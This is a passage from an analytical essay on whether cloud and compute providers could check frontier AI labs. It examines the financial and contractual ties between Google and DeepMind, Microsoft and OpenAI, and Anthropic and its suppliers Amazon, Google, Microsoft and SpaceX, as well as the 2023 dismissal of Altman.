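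Owning a lab outright gives a company a stronger incentive to prevent harm than a partial stake would, but also a stronger incentive to keep supplying the lab with compute. If a Google model causes a disaster, Google cannot blame a separate cloud provider. Alphabet reported revenue of $120 billion for a single quarter in 2026, so it could pay damages that would bankrupt a start-up, and a scandal at the lab would also hurt Search and Google Cloud. But if refusing compute cut a lab's value by $50 billion, a sole owner would lose the full amount, while an investor with 27 per cent would lose $13.5 billion.

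### Checks inside one company

An internal safety board could know more than any outside cloud provider. If management gave them access, its members could read the code, inspect the training data and ask the researchers what the job was for, so the board could easily satisfy the first of the four conditions. Refusal is also technically easy, as the paused projects of 2024 show. A legal right to refuse is harder to secure, because an internal board has only the authority the company gives it. Pichai could overrule a safety board he had set up, and Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's directors. A law could give such a board the final word on certain training runs and protect its members from dismissal, but the board's independence would then come from the law rather than the company.

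Directors' motives are a bigger obstacle. Alphabet's board already has a Risk & Compliance Committee, created in October 2025 according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). A director who is not an employee receives $75,000 a year in cash and $350,000 in Alphabet stock, and must hold at least $1 million of that stock within five years. Alphabet says this aligns directors' interests with those of shareholders, and it is a normal, good way to protect shareholders. But requiring directors to own stock is close to the opposite of the US ban on auditors owning shares in their clients. A safety board that protected the public would need members with no Alphabet stock and no hope of a later job there.

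Functional separation would go further, by giving Google Cloud its own management, accounts, staff and information while Alphabet still owned it. Regulators have tried this in other industries, as a later section describes. DeepMind would have to apply for compute in writing, like any other customer, which would create a record that a regulator could inspect. Google Cloud could also refuse DeepMind and lose almost nothing, because it could rent the chips to customers already waiting for TPUs.

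Google Cloud's managers would still work for Alphabet, which pays its executives mainly in shares, so they would have a financial reason to protect DeepMind's value unless their pay depended on the cloud business alone. If Google Cloud could no longer see inside DeepMind's work, it would know as little about the purpose of a job as an outside provider does. An exception for safety information might solve that, but managers could also use it to pass on commercial information. Whatever the rules, Pichai would still be in charge of both divisions and could intervene unless a regulator watched closely enough to stop him.

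In July 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, Hassabis proposed a standards body within the US government that would test frontier models before and after release. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the plan did not say what would happen if the body found a model dangerous. thezvi quotes both men. To stop a run at Google, such a body would need the power to order Google to shut it down in its own data centres, and a way to confirm that Google had done so.

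## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have separate managers and boards, so Microsoft could refuse OpenAI compute without refusing part of its own company, but the ties between them complicate this. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, rents data centres to it, holds a licence to its models and takes a share of its revenue. OpenAI has also committed to buying a very large amount of cloud services from Microsoft. The companies have rewritten these terms several times, and the recent versions have given OpenAI more freedom.

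OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Microsoft invested $1 billion in its for-profit arm in 2019, and Quartz (2026) lists further instalments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Under the 2019 deal, OpenAI could use only Microsoft's Azure for cloud computing, and only Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

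Several later terms depended on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human (Fortune, 2025). In the table, the October 2025 terms come from OpenAI (2025) and the April 2026 terms from OpenAI (2026). An API is the service through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Tie | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
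|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About $13 billion committed by 2023 | About 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
| Cloud | At first Azure only, later a right of first refusal for Microsoft | No right of first refusal, but API sales only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, with Azure as primary partner and first to get new products |
| Licence | Rights that OpenAI might end or change by declaring AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032, even after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
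| Revenue share | Reportedly 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Purchases | Cloud services from Azure | A further $250 billion of Azure services | No change announced |

### Shares

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its parent is the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which received 26 per cent of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft. Microsoft's holding fell to about 25 per cent in June 2026 and 24 per cent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

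The shares entitle Microsoft to part of OpenAI's growth but do not let it run the company. In its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft accounts for the stake by the equity method, which companies use when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it. Microsoft also warns in the report that it has limited ability to control or influence its partners.

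Microsoft's shares in OpenAI give it a reason not to withhold compute, and they don't make withholding it any easier. Dilution has not removed that reason, because OpenAI's value has risen faster than Microsoft's percentage has fallen. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February 2026. At that price, Microsoft's 24 per cent stake was worth about $175 billion, $40 billion more than its larger stake was worth in October 2025. If withholding compute cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, Microsoft would lose about $17.5 billion on its shares alone, compared with $13.5 billion in October 2025.

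### Exclusive cloud supply

While Azure was OpenAI's only cloud, Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's training runs and ChatGPT by withdrawing service. Doing so would also have damaged Microsoft's own products, since Copilot, its AI assistant, relied on the same models.

The arrangement broke down because OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft could supply. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft (2025) welcomed the project and said it would keep its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API until 2030. OpenAI also turned to CoreWeave, Google and Oracle for compute that year, according to CNBC. In October, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

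By October 2025 OpenAI could train models in other companies' data centres, but it still had to sell API access through Azure. The April 2026 agreement let it serve all its products from any cloud. For Microsoft's potential role as a check on OpenAI, the October change therefore mattered more for large training runs, and the April change for mass deployment.

Microsoft could still cause serious delay. If it suspended a large training run on Azure, OpenAI would have to find tens of thousands of free chips elsewhere at a time when every large provider is short of them. OpenAI might copy the half-trained model to another data centre within days but then wait months for capacity. The delay would give a regulator time to investigate, but it would not stop the run permanently.

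It is less clear whether Microsoft has the right to do this. Microsoft tells its shareholders that it may change how it allocates capacity as it manages shortages and demand, but this warning about commercial risk does not establish that OpenAI's contract allows a suspension on safety grounds. A contract to sell $250 billion of services would normally oblige the seller to deliver them, so Microsoft might be in breach if it refused without an agreed reason. The companies did not address the point in either announcement.

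### The licence

Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's models in its own products. The October 2025 agreement extended this right to 2032 and included models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which covered confidential methods and models meant only for research or internal use, would last until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. This research category did not include model weights or the code for running models, and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

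The research rights could have made Microsoft better informed than an ordinary cloud provider, because they gave it a claim to systems that OpenAI might never release. But a right to use research falls well short of a right to inspect a training run as it happens. The April announcement covers only "models and products", so outsiders cannot tell whether the research rights are still in force.

The licence complicates divided authority because it gives Microsoft, which already has the chips, rights to the weights as well. In the military comparison, this is like giving the air force its own bombs. If the two companies fell out, Microsoft could go on running models it already had, while OpenAI would need to find other compute. The licence therefore strengthens Microsoft's position against OpenAI, but it also creates a second company that might misuse the models without the other's help. Contract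 terms limit what Microsoft may do with the models but do not physically prevent it from breaking those terms.

Microsoft is also free to compete with OpenAI. Since October 2025 it has been able to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. At first, any model it built toward AGI with OpenAI's technology had to stay below a compute limit until OpenAI declared AGI. That limit was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. Microsoft had already listed OpenAI among its competitors in 2024.

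### What the AGI clause did

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune describes this as a possible means of ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might make the declaration too early. The clause was unusual for a commercial contract, since the investor stood to lose access just when the technology became most valuable. It might have kept the most capable models from Microsoft, but OpenAI had a financial interest in declaring AGI, and the clause did not stop OpenAI from using those models itself.

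Under the October agreement, an independent expert panel would check OpenAI's declaration. If the panel confirmed it, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its remaining research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but keep its licence to models and products. For the first time, an outside body would have had a formal role in judging how capable OpenAI's models were. The panel's role was to settle the two companies' obligations to each other. It could not order either company to stop a training run, and it would have acted only after OpenAI made a declaration.

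In April 2026 the companies replaced those conditions with simpler ones. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays its revenue share until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel in its announcement. The change removed a reason for OpenAI to declare AGI prematurely and for Microsoft to dispute the claim. It also removed the only published term under which outsiders would have assessed OpenAI's models, and it fixed Microsoft's access to them for years, however capable they become.

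### Revenue and purchases

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. According to Ámbito, TechCrunch drew on leaked documents to put the net payments at $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of some revenue until the April agreement ended that arrangement.

Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, so it gains from OpenAI's growth even if the computing takes place outside Azure. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 for work done in an Oracle data centre, Microsoft receives $20 under the reported terms.

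The cap may weaken this incentive. Suppose it is $30 billion and OpenAI is on course to reach it in 2028. A one-month interruption in sales would then delay some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft but leave the total unchanged. If OpenAI was not going to reach the cap by 2030, every $100 of lost sales would cost Microsoft $20. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the cap in April, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

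OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft are the larger tie at present. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. In the next quarter it received $10 billion from OpenAI, almost 11 per cent of its total revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. An analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributes about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

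Microsoft has also signed leases in expectation of such demand. At the end of June 2026, $329.1 billion of these leases had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and some with conditions attached. Microsoft would owe that rent even if a large customer left.

Microsoft could still survive a break with OpenAI. It earned a net profit of $36.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and other customers would probably take much of the freed capacity. It therefore meets the fourth condition for a check, being able to survive the consequences of refusal, but has difficulty meeting the third, having reason to refuse.

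### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A crisis in the partnership in November 2023 tested another check on OpenAI, the non-profit's board. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to Particle News, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent about a year compiling a 52-page record accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

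Microsoft began work on a backup plan almost at once. According to The American Bazaar, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft was ready to bring OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff into an organisation that Microsoft controlled. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had left with him, along with everyone else at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the staff threatened to quit. Sutskever then backed Altman's return, and within days the board reinstated him.

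Much of the detail comes from 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave the most direct evidence of Microsoft's influence. California Insider quotes her saying that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus for us". She testified that it made employees' threats to leave much more credible and so gave Altman more leverage.

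The job offer and its effect on at least one director are therefore well documented, but the role of compute is an inference. AI researchers need chips to do their work, and a group that wanted to continue OpenAI's research would also have wanted its models. Microsoft had data centres and a licence to the models, so it could plausibly offer the staff a place to continue. A company with neither could have offered them salaries, but they would have had to start almost from scratch. Neither this inference nor Toner's account of the board's reasoning depends on Microsoft having threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute.

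Nadella's words partly support the inference. He told a magazine in 2023 that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" and was "below them, above them, around them". Under questioning, he said he had been trying to reassure customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. He may have been both reassuring customers and describing Microsoft's actual position, since customers had reason to feel reassured only if Microsoft could continue without OpenAI.

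The board's defeat has other explanations. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The staff might therefore have found another employer with plenty of chips. Nadella also complained that the directors never gave him clear reasons for the dismissal. If the board had explained itself better, more of the staff might have supported it. Toner's testimony is evidence that Microsoft's offer was an important cause, but nobody can say whether Altman would have returned without it.

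Microsoft also influenced who would supervise OpenAI afterwards. Nadella acknowledged internal messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, he opposed Diane Greene, a former Google executive, because of her ties to Google, a commercial rival. He also testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Redmondmag, 2026). That may accurately describe the contract, but Nadella still had a say in choosing OpenAI's directors.

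The episode shows how a compute provider can defeat someone else's check. The directors had the authority to act and used it, but they could not withstand the consequences once the people they were trying to restrain could work elsewhere. A safety board or regulator that stopped a project at OpenAI would face a similar problem if another company had the chips, the rights to the models and a reason to hire the staff. The episode does not show what Microsoft would do about a dangerous training run, because the board's complaint concerned Altman's honesty.

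Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. In a 2022 email that Musk's lawyer showed the court, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to how Microsoft had overtaken IBM, its larger partner, in personal computers. GeekWire reports that in court he called the decision to invest a "one-way door". If Microsoft believed it could not reverse that decision, it had good reason to rescue the OpenAI management it had backed.

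### Amazon's investment

OpenAI has since brought in a second hyperscaler as a shareholder. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of funding from Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia, including up to $50 billion from Amazon. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the April agreement with Microsoft removed a legal risk to the Amazon deal. This suggests that, before that agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights could still threaten OpenAI's arrangement with a competing cloud provider.

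At February's valuation, a $50 billion investment would give Amazon roughly 6 or 7 per cent of OpenAI. If a refusal cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, Amazon would lose about $5 billion on that stake, less than a third of what Microsoft would lose. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, which might gain from OpenAI's difficulties.

Amazon's arrival makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but it does little to divide supervision, because both cloud companies now gain from OpenAI's success. If one refused a job, the other could earn money by accepting it.

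### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI has described its dependence on Microsoft as a risk. In a document for investors in the February round, it said Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find enough other partners. An OpenAI spokesman told Windows Central that this was a standard legal disclosure and that similar language had been in place for years.

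Companies list many unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence that a break was coming. It is better evidence of Microsoft's power over OpenAI, because OpenAI was telling prospective investors that Microsoft could hurt it. In the same document, OpenAI put its compute commitments at about $665 billion through 2030. The $250 billion Azure order would be about 38 per cent of that if the whole order fell within the period. PitchBook also cites a report of a $300 billion contract with Oracle, which would make Oracle a larger supplier than Microsoft, measured by commitments.

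A public prospectus could settle some of the open questions, because US companies that list their shares generally have to describe the contracts they depend on and file copies of the most important ones. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft to regulators in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). It said it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", Mawson's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (2026) reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that by late October OpenAI planned to wait until 2027. The terms on suspending service are not yet public, but investors and regulators may therefore see them in 2027. The April agreement was still in force at the end of November 2026, according to the German stock report *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

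### More independent, or less powerful?

The looser terms have reduced what Microsoft would lose by refusing to serve OpenAI, mainly because a refusal would now do OpenAI less harm. Suppose a complete refusal under full exclusivity would have halved OpenAI's value. At a valuation of $730 billion, Microsoft's 24 per cent stake would have fallen by about $88 billion. If OpenAI can now move most of its work to other clouds and would lose only 10 per cent of its value, the stake would fall by about $17.5 billion, a fifth as much.

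Microsoft has gained little independence in any other sense. It still owns about a quarter of OpenAI, takes a share of its revenue and sells it more cloud services than before the terms loosened. Its greater freedom to build competing models gives it only a commercial reason to refuse OpenAI. Neither company has announced that Microsoft must examine dangerous work or that it would be protected if it stopped such work.

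On balance, the agreements of October 2025 and April 2026 reduced Microsoft's power over OpenAI as a provider and made it only slightly more independent of the company. In 2019, Microsoft could have shut OpenAI down but had invested in its success. Today it has more money at stake in OpenAI and can probably only delay its work. A government could still order Microsoft to suspend a computing job, but it would also have to reach OpenAI's other providers before the work moved to them.

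## Anthropic and the companies that supply its compute

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, makes the Claude models and buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. All four suppliers have models that compete with Claude, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. To list them, the company had to publish a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and amended on 2 and 10 November.

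The filing reveals much more about these ties than Microsoft and OpenAI have published about theirs. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the cancellation terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments as of 2 November. Most of the investment figures come from *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times), and the projected stakes come from *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

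| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $23 billion, plus about $10 billion agreed for the listing | Amount undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Projected stake after listing | 14.7 per cent | 13.7 per cent | Undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Votes | Generally none | Generally none | None on the shares it agreed to buy at the listing | None disclosed |
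| Minimum spending by Anthropic | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion | Fees for the initial periods only |
| Spending ceiling | None stated | None stated | None stated | $120.5 billion |
| Term | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Into 2029 |
| Cancellation | By Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right | By Anthropic, on the same ground | By Anthropic, on the same ground or for capacity not delivered | By either side on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
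| Rival models | Its own, and a stake in OpenAI | Gemini | Its own, and a stake in OpenAI | Grok |

Reports disagree about how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Mint's *Explained* gives $13 billion instead of $18 billion. The difference matches the $5 billion of shares Amazon bought under an agreement signed in April 2026, so the lower figure may not include that purchase.

Estimates of the stakes also depend on how they are calculated. In October, Bloomberg calculated that Amazon held roughly 9 per cent and Google at least 6.6 per cent. It counted shares that Anthropic may issue later, which lowers each existing holder's percentage, and left out Amazon's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon's projected 14.7 per cent stake is above the 12 per cent cap in its agreement, but Amazon can waive the cap.

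### Minimum payments and spending ceilings

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimums even if it uses less capacity. If it used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, for example, it would owe Amazon about $20 billion more.

The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, which Anthropic would approach only if both of its agreements with SpaceX ran into 2029. If both ended as early as the contracts allow, by the end of May 2027, Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion for the six months from December 2026.

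Published totals for Anthropic's compute spending conflict because some mix minimum commitments with maximum possible spending. In September Reuters, citing a confidential draft, reported planned spending of at least $518 billion over a decade. MarketWatch's October estimate of up to $807 billion added potential spending to firm commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, then put it at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports the last figure.

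The $900.9 billion is the most complete total, but it is not a minimum. About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total came under agreements that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that Anthropic also left out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments with no fixed amount.

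The minimum payments give Anthropic less reason to pause its own work. It expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Pausing a training run for safety reasons would not reduce the minimums, and withdrawing a model from sale would remove revenue Anthropic needs to pay them. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

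The contracts may also make it expensive for the supplier to refuse a job. If Amazon suspended a dangerous job without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic could claim a serious breach of contract and, if Amazon did not restore service, try to escape the rest of its $110 billion minimum commitment.

Amazon may have a right to suspend service to Anthropic on safety grounds, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its October prospectus. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a lease of chips from Broadcom, a chip designer. Rijo lists no cloud contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and no agreement with SpaceX.

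### Shares without votes

Anthropic has separated the right to vote from the right to share in its profits. It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
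| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, is meant to help the company balance profit against its public mission. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

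Amazon and Google cannot vote out Anthropic's management or use their votes to make Anthropic train a particular model. Amazon also has no seat on the board and cannot send an observer. This keeps decisions about models separate from the supply of compute, as divided authority requires.

But the lack of votes does not make Amazon or Google more willing to refuse Anthropic. A Class N share has the same claim on Anthropic's value as a Class A share, so its owner loses just as much if a refusal damages the company. Amazon can also sell its shares to an unrelated buyer, and they would then generally become voting shares.

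*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026. If withholding compute cut that value by 10 per cent, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, compared with the $17.5 billion Microsoft would lose on its OpenAI shares. Amazon's loss would also exceed two years of Anthropic's minimum payments, which average $11 billion a year. Anthropic values the notes $15.7 billion lower than Amazon does, but even at that valuation Amazon would lose about $22 billion.

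Google's projected stake would be worth about $140 billion at the top of the price range Anthropic set before listing. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore cost Google about $14 billion, less whatever Gemini gained. Microsoft's position is harder to estimate because the size of its stake in Anthropic is unknown, but its much larger stake in OpenAI could also gain from Anthropic's difficulties.

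Non-voting shares also make these ties less visible. Companies going public in the United States must list their main shareholders, as measured by voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Google's holdings therefore fall outside the sections of the prospectus meant to reveal such relationships. Alphabet refers to Anthropic only as "a private company" in its 2026 filings. A regulator that looked only for voting control would miss two of the largest financial interests in Anthropic.

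### Money and sales

Amazon and Google have also promised Anthropic money that depends on its growth. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity. Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion through December 2030. It can defer part of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and its share purchase at Anthropic's listing reduces the remaining sum by up to $10 billion.

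These conditions protect the investors but also reward expansion. If Anthropic delayed a model because it seemed dangerous, the lost sales might cause it to miss a revenue target and wait longer for Google's money. The effect is probably modest, since Anthropic says it has beaten such targets before and it has other sources of cash.

The companies that supply Anthropic's compute also sell Claude, which ties them more closely to Anthropic. A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can buy Claude through the same account. Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft do the same. Hindustan Times reports that these channels brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Half-year revenue was $16.3 billion, so nearly $8 billion came through the three clouds.

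The proportion may now be falling. EconoTimes gives 44 per cent for the first nine months of 2026, which implies about 40 per cent in the third quarter alone. But Anthropic was growing so quickly that its sales through cloud providers still came to nearly $7 billion that quarter.

A cloud provider that cut off Anthropic's compute could therefore lose compute sales, fees from selling Claude, and share value. Its cloud customers might also complain if Claude became slow or unavailable.

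Anthropic also depends on its compute suppliers to reach customers. In its prospectus, it describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. A provider could use these commercial advantages to put pressure on Anthropic without changing its access to compute. Google, for instance, could promote Gemini more heavily to customers who now buy Claude through Google Cloud.

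### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX has no disclosed shareholding in Anthropic, so its main financial tie to the lab is rent. The lease began with the Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traces how the deal then grew, using both companies' filings:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
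| Total if the agreements run to the end | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice | 90 days | 90 days |

By June the lease covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips and extended to xAI's own site, Colossus 2. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the agreed capacity by December 2026. After the initial periods, SpaceX could be out of one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

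SpaceX wanted this freedom. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX also cited the exit clause when the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it should publish the contracts. It replied that its business did not depend on them, that either side could leave without a contractual penalty, and that it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models.

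SpaceX had an interest in making that argument, since it did not want to file the contracts, and Anthropic has become a much larger customer since then. In the third quarter of 2026, a customer that SpaceX identifies only as "Customer B" supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue, or about $5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* says Bloomberg reported in October, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Customer B was Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level.

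Musk has also said that SpaceX has the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. It is unclear whether this is a term of the contract or only a statement of what he would do. The cancellation terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings cover only the initial periods and the 90 days' notice.

If the contract contains such a right, SpaceX can withdraw compute from Anthropic because of danger, which no published term allows Microsoft to do to OpenAI. Much would still depend on the wording, because a right that applies only after an AI system has done harm would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and a right to act on suspicion would give Musk great power over a competitor.

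### Could SpaceX restrain Anthropic?

Like other compute providers, SpaceX would struggle to learn what its customer uses the compute for. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and does not disclose how much each workload gets. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, which outsiders don't see. To tell a dangerous internal project from ordinary research, SpaceX would probably have to ask Anthropic and trust the answer.

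SpaceX has a clearer right to refuse than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but using it would take time. SpaceX cannot give notice before January 2027, and the 90-day notice period may be long enough for Anthropic to finish a training run or move it elsewhere. The clause would help SpaceX end a relationship with a lab it no longer trusted, but SpaceX could not stop a particular job in an emergency unless Musk's further right exists.

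Losing SpaceX's chips could still seriously restrict Anthropic in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. Neither company has confirmed that SpaceX supplied this compute, though the amount is close to what Customer B paid SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027. SpaceX could therefore stop supplying Anthropic before much of the capacity that might replace its chips was ready.

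SpaceX's commercial motives make it an unreliable judge of whether Anthropic's AI is dangerous. It has a reason to cut off Anthropic even without a danger, because xAI's Grok competes with Claude. But as long as Anthropic pays it $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX has a strong reason to overlook a real problem. Which motive prevails may depend on how much other customers would pay for the chips and how many chips xAI needs.

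Musk would also apply his own standard of harm. In February 2026, three months before leasing Anthropic a data centre, he accused Claude of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". He might therefore see political bias as harm to humanity, while a safety regulator would probably worry more about cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to seize power. He may have changed his mind before agreeing to the lease, or his objection may not have outweighed the business. No independent body would review his judgement, and Anthropic would have no obvious way to appeal except through the courts.

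SpaceX could probably survive a refusal if the chip shortage continued. Two months without a tenant would cost it about $6.2 billion in revenue at the full rate, and a year about $37 billion. Its finance chief said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year, which suggests that other customers would want the chips. But if demand for AI fell, Anthropic would be harder to replace, so SpaceX would have more reason to keep it.

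Amazon, Google and Microsoft could do without the income from Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors finds that Anthropic's minimum payments, averaged per year, equal 1.5 per cent of Amazon's total revenue, 4.1 per cent of Alphabet's and 2.1 per cent of Microsoft's. Amazon's shares in Anthropic are a much greater obstacle to refusing it compute than the sales are, whereas for SpaceX the obstacle is the sales.

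### The argument that Anthropic is independent

These ties may look less worrying from Anthropic's side. Its largest suppliers own non-voting minority stakes, and its founders control the general vote. It also buys from several companies that compete with one another. Its own software spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which the company says makes it less dependent on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

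Anthropic also has enough money that it does not have to obey an investor to get its next round of funding. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before raising about $81.3 billion in its public offering. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that the company is profitable in practice and has spent very little of what it has raised.

This argument is largely right about who runs Anthropic. Nothing in the filings suggests that Amazon or Google can dictate its research, and the founders' votes protect against a takeover. Investors without votes are also less likely to press a lab to release a model early than investors who can replace its directors.

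But divided authority also needs a supplier that is willing and able to stop Anthropic's work. Amazon and Google are less willing because they own shares in Anthropic, and each is less able because Anthropic has other suppliers. The arrangements that protect Anthropic from its suppliers therefore also make it harder for them to restrain it.

A large compute supplier could still slow Anthropic down considerably. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has available, and that moving work to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming" and might make its use of compute less efficient. It has begun to reduce its dependence on suppliers by leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it.

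## Chipmaker stakes and the effect of having many suppliers

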